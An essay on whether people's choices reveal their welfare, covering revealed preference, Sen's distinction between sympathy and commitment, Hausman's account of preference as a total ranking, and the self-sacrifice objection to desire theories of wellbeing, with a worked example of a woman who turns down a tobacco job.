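# Inferring welfare from choices when people act from commitment

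## Choice, preference and welfare

Welfare economics judges policies by their effect on people's welfare, meaning how well each person's life goes for that person. Philosophers tend to call this wellbeing. It can't be measured directly, so economists mostly infer it from choices. They find out what a person would pick and conclude that she is better off with it. People who build AI systems often do something similar when they train a system on what users click, buy or approve of. The inference is sensible for many ordinary purchases, but it can fail when people choose from principle or duty, or because a social role has taught them to put themselves last. A person can then have full information and think clearly, yet choose something that leaves her worse off than she might have been.

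### From choice to preference, and from preference to welfare

Economists infer welfare from choices in two steps. First, they take what a person chooses as showing what she prefers, meaning how she ranks the options. Second, they assume that satisfying her preferences makes her better off. In *On Sense and Preference*, the philosopher Fanciullo calls this the received view and suspects that its only attraction is practical, since if both steps hold, economists can measure welfare from choices alone.

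In 2016, the economist Bernheim set out three premises for inferring welfare from choices: each of us is the best judge of our own wellbeing; coherent, stable preferences govern those judgements; and preferences guide choices, so that "when we choose, we seek to benefit ourselves". His example is a policy that leads someone called Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Economists can investigate whether she would choose the salad, which is easier to settle than whether it makes her better off. This advantage helps to explain why the premises have survived decades of philosophical criticism. Bernheim himself gives up the premise of coherent, stable preferences, because people's choices shift with context, but he keeps the idea that choosers seek to benefit themselves. Standard policy evaluation, as Bernheim and Taubinsky describe it, assumes that people always choose what is best for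 them. According to *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025), philosophers and welfare economists still frequently assume that choices are a reliable guide to preferences, and often equate welfare with getting what one prefers.

The first step, from choice to preference, depends on what the chooser believes. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman illustrates this with Romeo, who takes poison because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead. Romeo could in fact have eloped with her, so an observer who inferred his preferences from his choice alone would conclude that he preferred death to eloping with Juliet. The step also requires that the person's ranking of the options stay the same from one choice to the next, and that this ranking, rather than a slip or a default, determine what the person does. The observer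 must also describe the options in enough detail. Hardly anyone prefers beer to coffee in all circumstances; the preference depends on the time of day, the weather and what is for breakfast.

The second step requires that the person be a good judge of what benefits her and that her preferences be about what benefits her. But a preference can be about almost anything. Hausman's character Marty, for example, may prefer that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. Fanciullo gives the example of someone who prefers to take on a harm in another person's place. Her preference isn't irrational, but satisfying it harms her.

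How much this matters depends on what welfare is. On a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied, so the second step, from preference to welfare, is close to a definition, and the difficulty is saying which desires count. Other theories identify welfare with happiness, or with a list of goods such as health and friendship. On these theories, preferences are evidence of welfare only to the extent that people know what will make them happy or healthy and are aiming at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences concludes that it seems impossible to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. People's choices respond to their concern for others, their views on justice and their attachment to traditions, whereas we expect a person's view of her own welfare to be about herself.

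### Revealed preference and utility

The revealed preference approach defines or infers a person's preferences from their choices. Many economists use the term "revealed preference" only for estimating preferences from market data, with some assumptions about what buyers believed. But Paul Samuelson, who began the formal work in 1938, hoped to remove all unobservable mental states from the theory of consumer choice.

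The core of the theory is a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person picks x when she could have had y, then whenever both are on offer and she picks y, x must also be among her picks. (She can have several picks because she may be indifferent between options and choose differently on different occasions.) Say that x "beats or ties" y if she picks x from some set that includes y. The axiom guarantees that this relation is a proper ranking. It covers every pair, since she must pick something when offered only x and y. It is also transitive. Suppose x beats or ties y, y beats or ties z, and she is offered all three. By the axiom, if z is among her picks, then y must be too, and if y is, then x must be too. So x is among her picks in every case, which means that x beats or ties z. An economist can therefore use her choices alone to construct a ranking on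 which she always picks the best available option.

The proof does not depend on her reasons for choosing. In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) complained that on these definitions anyone who chooses consistently appears to be maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Good manners occasionally lead people to violate the axiom. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest, Erna, politely declines the last apple in the bowl, but takes the apple when there is an orange beside it. But many principled people choose consistently, so a test for consistency cannot distinguish them from self-interested people.

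Hausman introduces utility only at the end, as a way of numbering a preference ranking. He imagines Jill listing her alternatives on lined paper, with preferred ones higher up and ties on the same line. She then numbers the lines however she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. These numbers are utilities. If a banana is one line above an apple, their utilities could be 2 and 1, or 900 and −4. Formally, if a function u represents her ranking, so does f(u) for any strictly increasing f. The size of the numbers and the gaps between them mean nothing, and a higher utility is not Jill's reason for choosing the banana.

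Utility is easily confused with welfare because economists took the word from the utilitarians, some of whom used it to mean a sensation, and because "she maximised her utility" still sounds a lot like "she did what was best for herself". Samuelson rejected the link in a 1937 paper on choices over time, writing that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed".

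### Sympathy and commitment

Sen begins by distinguishing two ways of caring about other people. Suppose a man learns that others are being tortured. If the knowledge makes him sick, Sen calls his concern sympathy, because the suffering of others directly lowers his own welfare. If he feels no worse himself but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, Sen calls his concern commitment.

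The standard inference from choice to welfare mostly holds for sympathy, since a man who stops torture because it distresses him also relieves his own distress. Sen called action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense. But commitment, he wrote, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", and much of economic theory relies on the two being identical. Committed action can be ordinary. *Amartya Sen's commitments*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, mentions telling the truth and working to the fullest extent of one's capabilities, alongside religious sacrifice and collective action.

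A person can act from commitment and still benefit. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, describe commitment as behaviour whose motivation is unrelated to the agent's welfare. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues from Sen's text that the reason for acting distinguishes commitment, whatever the agent expects to gain or lose. A woman who keeps a promise because she gave it, and happens to profit, has still acted from commitment. Learning that a choice was principled therefore removes the grounds for presuming that the chooser gained, without showing that it made her worse off.

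In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen again argued that a person can have good reason to pursue aims other than self-interest, however broadly one construes self-interest. He and Hausman disagree about whether a committed choice goes against the person's preferences or expresses them. They therefore disagree about whether the inference from choice to welfare fails at the step from choice to preference or at the step from preference to welfare.

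### A job turned down

A woman has two offers. A tobacco firm would pay her £60,000 a year and a hospital £45,000, and she takes the hospital job. Economists have a standard way to value such a choice. Write the worth of each job to her as its salary plus the money value of everything else about it, and call that second part h for the hospital and t for the tobacco firm. Her choice then implies:

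45,000 + h ≥ 60,000 + t, and therefore h − t ≥ 15,000.

The hospital job's other features are worth at least £15,000 a year more to her than the tobacco firm's. The arithmetic is correct, but "worth to her" can mean either that she would give up £15,000 for those features or that she benefits from them by that much. Her choice is consistent with at least four accounts of which meaning applies.

Perhaps she would enjoy the hospital work more. If so, the standard reading is right that she herself receives a benefit worth at least £15,000, and that her choice makes her better off.

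Alternatively, she may refuse because the harm to smokers would distress her. This is sympathy, and the conclusion about her welfare still holds if refusing spares her that distress. But Peacock points out that sympathy in Sen's sense is first of all a feeling about how others fare, whoever is responsible. If she is upset that people fall ill from smoking, she will be just as upset at the hospital, unless her refusal means that fewer of them smoke. If it doesn't, she gains from the choice only if the distress would have come from taking part or from having the harm in front of her all day.

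Now suppose that she turns down the tobacco job because she thinks the work is wrong, although she would be happier in it. If welfare is happiness, or anything close to it, she is worse off at the hospital, and her choice shows that she will sacrifice at least £15,000 for a principle. On that view, an analyst who counts the £15,000 as a benefit to her is treating a loss as a gain. A desire-satisfaction theorist could reply that she got what she most wanted, which was to keep out of the tobacco trade.

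In the fourth story, her family raised her to think that high pay is not for women, and £60,000 feels like somebody else's money. The calculation was based on the assumption that higher pay always makes a job more attractive, so it attributed the whole difference in pay to the hospital's other features, when it was mainly the higher salary that put her off. She has lost £15,000 a year without obviously gaining either pleasure in the work or a cause she believes in, so she is probably worse off. Social scientists call a preference like hers adaptive, meaning that she formed or lowered it in response to deprivation or a restrictive role. Such cases are hard to interpret because she may still be quite content at the hospital.

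Choices of this general kind are reflected in real wages. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) had people rate how immoral various industries are and matched the ratings with Swiss labour-market records. Industries rated more immoral paid more, even after the economists controlled for many worker and job characteristics. Dishonest work also paid more in laboratory markets where the tasks differed only in whether they involved dishonesty and harm to a good cause. One of these experiments fixed the number of people hired, so staying out prevented no harm, and workers who took the dishonest job could even pay to reduce the damage. Morally motivated participants were still reluctant to take it.

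That result counts against the idea that such people refuse only to reduce harm, but it doesn't show whether they gain by refusing. Some may have been protecting their image in their own eyes or other people's, which is arguably a benefit to them. Others may have refused only because they thought the work wrong. The study's model doesn't distinguish between these motives. A worker's payoff from a job is the wage, minus a term for effort, minus her aversion to immoral acts multiplied by how immoral the job seems. The employer therefore has to pay for aversion as well as effort, and the formula predicts the same refusal from the woman whom the harm would distress and the woman who would be happier at the tobacco firm.

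Observing more of her choices would help somewhat. If the hospital raised its offer to £60,000, the woman in the first three stories would be delighted and the woman in the fourth might hesitate. If she accepted £60,000 from a biscuit company for the same daily tasks as at the tobacco firm, enjoyment of hospital work would be an unlikely explanation for her original choice. Distress and principle are harder to separate, because both are reactions to tobacco and either can be strong enough to outweigh the money. Sen held that observing actual choices could not establish how much commitment there is, and that part of the evidence would have to come from introspection and discussion.

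There are other kinds of evidence. Philosophers can examine what preference and welfare would have to be for self-sacrifice to be possible, and whether a society should count people's concern for others when it adds up their welfare. Economists and computer scientists can use formal models to work out how much an observer could infer from choices if people have aims besides their own good. The computer scientists are interested in reward learning, which uses human behaviour to infer a score for an AI system to maximise. Experimenters can test whether people who give money away end up better off, and whether that depends on their having chosen to give. Survey researchers can ask people whether they would ever choose an option they expect to be worse for them. Fieldworkers can find out how women who were raised to put themselves last understand their own interests, and what happens when their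 circumstances change. Companies that run recommender systems, the software that decides what to show each user next, have for years treated clicks and viewing time as signs of benefit, so their record can show whether users were better off for getting more of what they clicked on.

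## Sen and Hausman on whether preference is a single ranking

Economists use the word "preference" both for the ranking that explains what a person buys and for a measure of her welfare. Amartya Sen objected to this in a 1973 paper, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, and at greater length in *Rational Fools* four years later. He complained that economic theory gives each person a single ordering of the options, which is supposed to describe what she does, represent her interests and sum up her view of what ought to be done. Sen called someone who had one ordering for all these purposes a rational fool. Her choices might always be consistent, but she could not tell what suits her from what she thinks right.

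Sen did not much mind which meaning "prefers" had. In everyday English, "she prefers x" can mean that x is better for her, and economists can reasonably define it to mean that she would choose x. Sen objected to using both definitions at once. If "prefers" means both "chooses" and "is better off with", then people always choose what is best for them, which looks like an empirical finding but follows from the definitions alone. If we use only one definition, we have to find out whether a given choice benefited the chooser. Sen expected that it often would not. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* quotes his line that choice may be a "compromise among a variety of considerations", of which the chooser's welfare is only one.

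Sen proposed describing people with more than one ranking. A person can rank her options by how well off each would leave her, by what she would actually choose, and by what morality requires. She can also rank these rankings. Sen imagined someone who disapproves of killing animals and wishes he liked vegetarian food, but finds it revolting. A record of what he eats would show that he prefers meat, but not that he wishes he liked vegetarian food.

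### Hausman's total ranking

As Peter and Schmid explain, Daniel Hausman agrees with Sen that economists have neglected commitment, but he thinks the theory of rational choice has room for it. He proposed his own account of preference in a 2005 paper, developed it in a 2012 book, *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, and defended it against three critics in a later essay (Hausman 2024).

Hausman starts from what preferences would have to be like for economists' models to work. Textbooks typically present only completeness and transitivity as axioms. He counts five, because economists rely on all of them when they use preferences to predict choices:

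1. Completeness. Given any two alternatives, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity. If she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then she ranks x at least as high as z.
3. Context independence. Her ranking of x and y does not change with the circumstances or with what else is on offer.
4. Stability. Her ranking stays largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
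5. Choice determination. If she knows which alternatives are available, she never picks one while preferring another, and if she prefers one to all the rest, she picks it.

The argument about morality depends on choice determination. Suppose a woman's preferences left out her moral commitments, and she ranked a well-paid job at a tobacco firm above a hospital job. She knows she can have either, but takes the hospital job on principle. She has then chosen one alternative while preferring another that she knew was available, which choice determination rules out. To keep the axiom, an economist must conclude that this ranking was not her preference ranking. Her preferences have to include her principles, along with her tastes, affections, grudges and anything else that motivates her, leaving out only her beliefs and the constraints on her.

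Hausman calls preferences of this kind "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank alternatives, which wants and wishes need not do. They are subjective because they rank the alternatives as the person understands them. They are total because they reflect everything the person cares about, unlike partial rankings, such as Jill's ranking of her options by how much she would enjoy them or by how much they would help her uncle. Neither of these will match her total ranking unless it covers the only thing she cares about. Her total ranking need not be wise, since parts of it may rest on a whim and she might give it up if she thought harder.

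None of the axioms refers to welfare. Hausman says that people who consistently sought pain and suffering for themselves could satisfy the axioms as easily as people who consistently pursued their own interests.

Hausman's argument is valid, but it depends on the axioms, and he doesn't think they are strictly true of anyone. People can't compare every option with every other, and they often settle for one that is good enough. He regards the axioms as idealisations that come reasonably close to the truth in limited settings, such as when a buyer who knows the market chooses from a short list of cars. This leaves room for Sen's view. If a principled person sometimes acts against her own ranking, then choice determination is false of her, and Hausman's argument gives no reason to think that her principles are in the ranking. Hausman has shown what economists must mean by "preference" while they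 use the model, but how closely people who act from commitment fit that model is a separate question.

### The tobacco job in both vocabularies

The woman who took £45,000 a year at a hospital over £60,000 at a tobacco firm puts the hospital first in her total ranking, whether she chose it because of enjoyment, distress, principle or upbringing. If welfare is happiness, or something close to it, a ranking by her own welfare would put the tobacco firm first when she chose on principle, and probably also when she chose because of her upbringing.

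Sen would say that the woman who refuses on principle acts against her welfare ranking and follows another. Hausman would say that she does what she most prefers, and would then ask why she prefers it. The two descriptions are fairly easy to translate into each other. Sen's welfare ranking is one of Hausman's partial rankings, and the ranking Sen infers from her choices is close to Hausman's total ranking, provided she understands her options. So whether she acted "against her preferences" depends on what "preferences" means. Both deny that her choice entails that she benefited from it.

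Hausman's way of putting it, with one ranking and an analysis of what went into it, can also be written in pounds. Call the difference that the jobs' other features make to her welfare w, and the weight she gives to principle m, both measured in favour of the hospital. She gave up £15,000 a year in salary, so her choice implies:

w + m ≥ 15,000.

Her gain or loss in welfare is w − 15,000. If she would have found the tobacco work slightly more pleasant, by an amount worth £2,000 a year to her, then w is −2,000, she is £17,000 a year worse off at the hospital, and m, the weight she gives to principle, must be at least £17,000. If instead she loves hospital work and w is 20,000, she is £5,000 a year better off, and m could be zero. Her choice is consistent with both cases because it shows only that w and m add up to at least £15,000, which doesn't limit either one alone.

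The calculation assumes that she would trade her principle for money at some rate. Perhaps she wouldn't work for a tobacco firm at any salary, and then no finite value of m is large enough. She can still have a total ranking. Suppose she cares only about salary and avoiding tobacco, and let s be a job's salary in thousands of pounds. We can give each tobacco job the score s/(1 + s) and every other job the score 1 + s/(1 + s). Every tobacco job then scores below 1, every other job scores at least 1, and within each group higher pay means a higher score. She maximises this score, which is a utility in the economists' sense because it just numbers her ranking. An absolute principle is therefore compatible with a total ranking, but the usual practice of putting a price on everything in the ranking no longer works.

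A total ranking is less helpful for understanding how she made up her mind. Hausman concedes this, describing the total notion of preference as a modelling choice that suits many of economists' purposes in explaining and predicting choices but suits the study of deliberation very badly. He also grants that most people outside economics think of a preference as something that duty can override. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson sided with Sen in a 2001 paper, *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"*, where she objected to using a single concept of preference in theories of behaviour, welfare and rationality.

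Hausman thinks that allowing many concepts of preference would spoil the simple structure that makes the economic theory of choice useful. He also has a point about clarity, since an economist with several senses of "preference" can switch between them without noticing, which was Sen's original complaint. But a single total ranking carries a similar danger. "She got what she most preferred" suggests that she is better off, and on Hausman's definition she may not be. One ranking is enough to predict whether she will accept an offer, but anyone who wants to know how she fares at the hospital must separate w from m, whatever they call the two parts.

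The woman whose family taught her to avoid high pay is a harder case for an analysis of her ranking. In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd (2014) describes a distinction Sen drew in the 1980s between a person's agency, in which she forms and pursues her own aims, and her wellbeing. Meeting an obligation can serve her aims while harming her wellbeing. On the standard economic model, as Cudd explains it, wellbeing matters only to the extent that the person herself ranks it. If this woman has learned to give the extra £15,000 no weight, an analyst could list everything she finds relevant and still miss what she has lost. To see the loss, the analyst needs a view of her welfare that does not come from her ranking.

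### Rules that go beyond a person's own goals

Sen went on to make a stronger claim, which is harder to translate into Hausman's terms. Cudd sets out three assumptions that Sen separated within the idea of self-interest. *Self-centred welfare* means that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption. *Self-welfare goal* means that her only goal is her own welfare. *Self-goal choice* means that she chooses whatever best achieves her goals, regardless of other people's goals. Sympathy violates self-centred welfare but is compatible with self-welfare goal. Someone who works for a cause at her own expense violates self-welfare goal but may still satisfy self-goal choice, because the cause is her goal.

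Sen held that people can also depart from self-goal choice. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* he argued that living in a society gives a person possible reasons to consider other people's goals. She can then follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others.

In a hypothetical case, two directors raise money for different charities from the same list of donors. If each sends one appeal a year, each raises £50,000. If one sends ten and the other sends one, the first raises £60,000 and the second £30,000. If both send ten, the donors grow tired and each director raises only £40,000. Each wants to raise as much as possible for her own charity, and whatever the other does, she raises more by sending ten, since £60,000 is more than £50,000 and £40,000 is more than £30,000. Both therefore send ten, and each raises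 £40,000 when £50,000 was possible. This happens because each director pursues her own goal, not because either is selfish, since neither keeps any of the money.

The game has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, which Sen used in his 1973 paper. The players can better satisfy their real preferences if they all act as though they had different ones. Suppose the directors follow a rule of restraint and each send one appeal. An observer who inferred their preferences from this would conclude that neither wanted another £10,000 for her cause, when in fact both did.

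A defender of Hausman would naturally reply that the restrained director must care about something besides money for her charity, perhaps fairness or loyalty to a colleague. If so, that concern belongs in her total ranking, and she is again doing what she most prefers.

The philosopher Philip Pettit raised a related objection in 2005. He distinguished commitments that modify a person's goals from commitments that displace them. It is easy to understand a director whose goals change so that she also wants the other charity to do well, but much less clear what it would mean for her to act on someone else's goal without making it her own. If she holds back the nine extra appeals on purpose, her aim in doing so seems to be her own goal, simply because she is pursuing it. Peter and Schmid report that Pettit, like Hausman, thinks rational choice theory can accommodate committed action. He distinguishes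 "phenomenal" desires, roughly those that a person feels, from "non-phenomenal" ones, so a dutiful act that the director feels no desire to perform is consistent with the theory.

Cudd presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If a commitment moves a person from outside, her action does not express her own agency, but if it moves her from within, it has not displaced her goals. Cudd responds with the idea of tacit commitment, which regulates a person's behaviour without her making it conscious or explicit. A director might send one appeal a year because that is how people in her line of work behave, and the idea of sending ten might never occur to her. The restraint is hers, although she is not pursuing restraint as a goal. This plausibly explains much ordinary decency. It may also fit the woman who avoids high pay, since Cudd warns that some commitments are morally suspect and mentions oppressed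 people who come to believe that they deserve second-class treatment. It is less convincing for people who decide to give something up knowing exactly what they are losing, and they are central to Sen's case.

For them, the more promising defence relies on groups. According to Peter and Schmid, Anderson connected the rationality of committed action with the structure of collective intentions, and Schmid argued that Sen's claim makes perfect sense if the goals in question are collective. A director who thinks this way asks what the two of them should do. Together they raise £100,000 if each sends one appeal, £90,000 if one of them sends ten, and £80,000 if both do. The best plan for the pair is to send one each, so she does her part and sends one. Pettit can reply that she has then adopted the pair's goal as her own. The two sides now agree about what she does and how she reasons, but disagree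 about what counts as "her" goal.

The dispute still has substance. The restrained director might happily send ten appeals if her rival were a commercial firm that had never accepted the rule. If so, no ranking of the sums raised will predict what she does. Her ranking has to cover outcomes described in more detail, such as "£50,000, with the rule kept" and "£60,000, with the rule broken". But an economist who may add as much detail as he likes can fit a ranking to nearly any behaviour, and we then learn very little from being told that "she chose what she most preferred". When other philosophers took up Hausman's account, the main issue became how finely to describe the alternatives.

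### Whether economists need a definition of preference

In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) denied that economists use, or ought to use, Hausman's notion of preference. He credited Hausman with a useful model of the theory but thought that preferences in economics need no explicit definition of the kind Hausman seeks. He took Hausman to hold that people form preferences by exhaustively comparing everything that matters to them, and he argued that cognitive science had more or less refuted this. He added that the leading postwar economists had treated preferences as a starting point and refused to explain where they came from.

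Hausman replied that he had never supposed people make such comparisons. Nobody could, which is one of his reasons for regarding the axioms as idealisations. He admitted that some of his own wording had encouraged Angner's reading. He also accepted the historical claim about economists such as Paul Samuelson, but thought they were wrong about their own practice, which requires them to treat preferences as states of mind. After this, Hausman saw little left to disagree about. His reply makes the total ranking a more modest idea. Calling the hospital job her preference means only that she ranks it higher and that the ranking guides what she does, whether she weighed her conscience against the salary for a month or threw away the tobacco firm's letter at once.

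Hausman conceded more to Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, who proposed that preferences are dispositions to choose. These dispositions depend on beliefs, and committees, animals and robots can have them as well as people. Hausman found this compelling. He now offers his own view, that preferences are mental states, as an account of human preferences only, and accepts that it is less general than one that identifies preferences with choices.

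Critics of revealed preference had long pointed out that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example of Guala's, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed, so they behave identically despite having opposite preferences. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gave the fullest defence of revealed preference in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She answered that economists need only a little psychology, and can go on treating preference as choice if they describe the options as the chooser sees them. On that description, Tony is not choosing between the two restaurants. Hausman responded that Vincent and Tony then no longer make the same choice, and that nobody could discover this by watching where they eat.

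A second paper, Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), gave positive reasons for leaving motives out. People act from habit, impulse, calculation and a sense of obligation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. If preferences are just patterns in choice, an economist can apply the same mathematics to every consistent chooser, including the rats and pigeons that researchers have studied with it. Thoma also argued that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be the thoughts that explain what people do. Someone drinks coffee because she wants some. But a preference that stays fixed in every context has to be about something more specific, such as drinking coffee in the morning when she is not running late and there is enough left for her flatmate, and few people have attitudes to anything that specific.

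Hausman agreed that context independence is an idealisation, but thought it harmless when the varying circumstances don't affect the choice under study. If a woman drinks tea before important meetings to calm her nerves, an economist can add meetings to the description and leave out the flatmate. He pointed out that choices are no more finely described than wants, since an observer sees only coffee one day and tea the next.

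He also argued that economists need preferences about things that nobody chooses. Individual voters do not choose who wins an election, but predicting their votes requires knowing whom they want to win. In a game where one player moves first, her best move depends on how she ranks outcomes that only the other player can choose between. Thoma can appeal to what people *would* choose if they could, but Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is a prediction rather than a choice, and that the disposition behind it is itself a mental preference.

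Another objection to revealed preference is that it makes explanation circular. If "she prefers the hospital job" only means that she chooses it, her preference cannot explain her choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replied that the objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed-preference theorists should reject. They should hold instead that explaining means unifying, or bringing many separate facts under a few patterns. If the woman had also turned down work in gambling and in arms, one ranking might cover all three refusals, and learning that they belong together would be informative. The pattern would still not show whether she refused out of distress or principle.

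In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) accepts that economists may idealise, but still worries that a description detailed enough to make someone's choices consistent may not match anything in that person's mind. A single model that has to fit both behaviour and thoughts may therefore fail at one of them. She recommends that economists first choose whichever description best captures the choices, and use it to find out which features of an option make a person more likely to pick it. They can then ask what states of mind explain the pattern. Thoma expects that the answers will usually be partial evaluations, not total ones.

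That brings Thoma, who defends revealed preference, surprisingly close to Sen, who wanted to keep a person's various reasons apart. In the example of the two job offers, Thoma's first stage might establish that the woman is less likely to accept a job if the employer sells tobacco. Whether she would have been happier at the tobacco firm depends on her reasons, which are left to the second stage.

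## Self-sacrifice as an objection to desire theories of wellbeing

A desire-satisfaction theory of wellbeing may imply that the woman who took the hospital job on principle is better off there, a conclusion that neither Sen nor Hausman has to accept. If she knew exactly what both jobs were like and wanted the hospital job more, the theory seems to imply that she did what was best for her. The same reasoning applies to anyone who knowingly gives something up, so the theory seems to make self-sacrifice impossible.

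### Overvold's argument

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, turned this worry into the standard objection to desire theories. His target was the view that a person's interest lies in whatever she most wants to do, all things considered, once she is fully informed. On that view every desire that survives full information counts, so a wish for someone else's happiness counts alongside a wish for a good meal. When her desires conflict, her informed preference settles which act is best for her. The argument runs as follows:

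1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, the agent knows what she will lose by it, and some available alternative would have been better for her.
2. If an act is voluntary, it is what the agent most wants to do.
3. If she is also informed, it is what she most wants to do when informed.
4. According to the theory, what she most wants to do when informed is best for her.
5. So no alternative would have been better for her, and the act is not a self-sacrifice.

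Overvold claimed that a voluntary act is always what the agent most wants. People who act from duty may seem to be counterexamples, but he replied that he was using "want" for any motive, so in his sense a dutiful person wants to do her duty.

His main example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. The father isn't rich, but he has a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The insurance pays for his sons' education, and they go on to have happy lives. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds that if the father had lived, he would have failed to raise the money and occasionally felt guilty, but would have got over it and had a long and satisfying life, while his sons did a little less well. The father knows all this when he decides. It seems obvious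 that he gave up a good life for his sons, but the theory implies that he gave up nothing, since he chose the life he preferred.

The example works only if the guilt about not giving would pass. As Heathwood points out, if someone would feel so guilty about not giving to charity that she would end up worse off than if she had given, giving is not a sacrifice, though she may still deserve praise for it.

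Many philosophers accepted the argument. Richard Brandt, whose earlier theory was its main target, agreed in 1982 that satisfying some desires does not add to a person's welfare. James Griffin credited Overvold when he wrote that desire accounts have difficulty distinguishing selfish from selfless action, and Stephen Darwall cited Overvold with approval. L. W. Sumner objected that, on a desire theory, people maximise their own interest whenever they do what they most want. His objection resembles Sen's earlier charge of "definitional egoism".

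A defender of the desire theory could dispute the objection's account of self-sacrifice instead of revising the theory. In 2009 Connie Rosati argued that self-sacrifice means losing part of oneself, such as a limb, one's psychological integrity or a central project, and that it need not lower one's welfare. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, replies with the case of a person who donates a kidney to a stranger, then learns that he is a billionaire and receives a large share of his fortune as a reward. She has lost part of her body, but it would be odd to say that she sacrificed herself. Rosati's definition also leaves the original difficulty, because the desire theory would still imply that people can't knowingly choose what is worse for themselves.

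One can also deny that people act only on desires. If a moral belief can move someone by itself, she can do her duty without satisfying any desire. But this reply makes a theory of welfare depend on a disputed theory of motivation, and it covers only some cases. Mariqueo-Russell imagines someone who gives her life to save a person she loves, while believing that he will do great harm. The sacrifice goes against her moral beliefs, so a desire must have moved her. Most defenders of desire theories have therefore revised the claim that what an informed person most wants is best for her.

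### Counting only some desires

Overvold himself wanted to keep a desire theory. He proposed that an act is in a person's interest if she would most want to do it when fully informed and moved only by desires for outcomes that logically require her to exist when they occur. The father's desire to enjoy a long life counts because he must exist to enjoy it, but his desire that his sons finish college doesn't, because they can finish whether or not he is alive. Without that second desire, he would presumably choose to live, so living is in his interest and dying is a sacrifice.

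The restriction seems to exclude too much. Parents want their children to flourish and fans want their team to win, and neither outcome requires the parent or the fan to exist. Heathwood asks how any theory of welfare, let alone a desire theory, could deny that things went well for a fan in at least one respect if her heart's desire was for her team to win and it did. Overvold's partial answer was that if the win makes her happy, her desire to be happy counts, because she must exist to be happy. But then the win only causes something good for her. A hedonist, who thinks that welfare consists of pleasure, would say much the same, but the attraction of a desire theory was that getting what she wanted is itself good for her.

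The restriction also counts too many desires as relevant to wellbeing. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, discusses David Velleman's objection that I can't do my duty unless I exist, so my desire to do it passes the test and satisfying it benefits me, even when duty requires a great sacrifice. Mariqueo-Russell makes a similar point about the desire not to commit tax fraud, which is a desire about oneself, although people commit tax fraud precisely because honesty costs them money. In the hospital case, if the woman's overriding desire is to earn her living honestly, Overvold's theory implies that she is better off for satisfying it. His restriction works for a father who cares about his sons, but many people who act from commitment care about what they themselves do.

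Brandt (1991), in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, found the restriction counterintuitive and gave up on desire theories altogether. One reason was that we don't think an event is worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it happens. Another was that desire theories have no sensible account of what is good for people whose desires change.

Barrett thinks a restriction can still work if it concerns the person for whose sake one wants something, which he calls the desire's target. On his theory, a thing is good for me to the extent that I desire it for my own sake. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is, and Barrett adds the target as a fourth element. A father can want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the two desires may have the same object and strength. Barrett argues that the difference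 need not lie in a further aim, such as getting a warm glow for himself, because targets can differ even when there is no further aim. I might want a friend's child to survive, as an end in itself, for the child's sake, for my friend's sake, or for nobody's in particular. He concludes that a desire's target is a basic psychological fact.

This theory gives plausible answers where the earlier restriction failed. A woman who does her duty because it is her duty isn't doing it for her own sake, while a fan can want her team to win for her own sake. The theory may seem circular, since "for my own sake" sounds similar to "because it would be good for me". Barrett denies that it is, and if targets are as basic as he says, we can recognise them without first knowing what welfare is. But they may be hard to recognise in practice, because motives mix. Two partners who will share the credit for a joint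 project equally can each want it to succeed for her own sake, for the other's, or for both in any proportion.

### Ranking lives and adding up satisfactions

In 2011, Heathwood replied by counting every desire, but in a different way. He distinguishes two theories that philosophers often conflate. Under *Life Preferentism*, the best life for a person is the one she prefers among her possible lives, or would prefer with all the facts vividly in mind. Under *Desire Satisfactionism*, the value of each life for her is the sum of the desires satisfied in it, weighted by strength, minus those that are not. A desire is satisfied if what the person wants comes about, whether or not she feels satisfied.

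Suppose that the father's short life contains one satisfied desire relevant to the comparison, a desire of strength 10 that his sons go to college. His long life contains satisfactions with a total strength of 40 and frustrations with a total strength of 8, mostly from his recurring regret about the college.

Short life: 10

Long life: 40 − 8 = 32

He prefers the short life, so according to Life Preferentism it is better for him. According to Desire Satisfactionism, the long life is better by 22, and he sacrifices that much by dying, even though he knows what he is doing. When he decides, nothing matters to him as much as the college. But most of the 40 comes from desires he would have had later, and these count as much as equally strong desires he has now.

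A sacrifice doesn't have to involve dying. In Darwall's example, Sheila has a degenerative disease that will destroy her memory unless she buys a fairly cheap medicine, but she prefers to spend the money on rebuilding a war-ravaged city. Mariqueo-Russell explains that her loss comes later, when the disease frustrates the desires she has by then.

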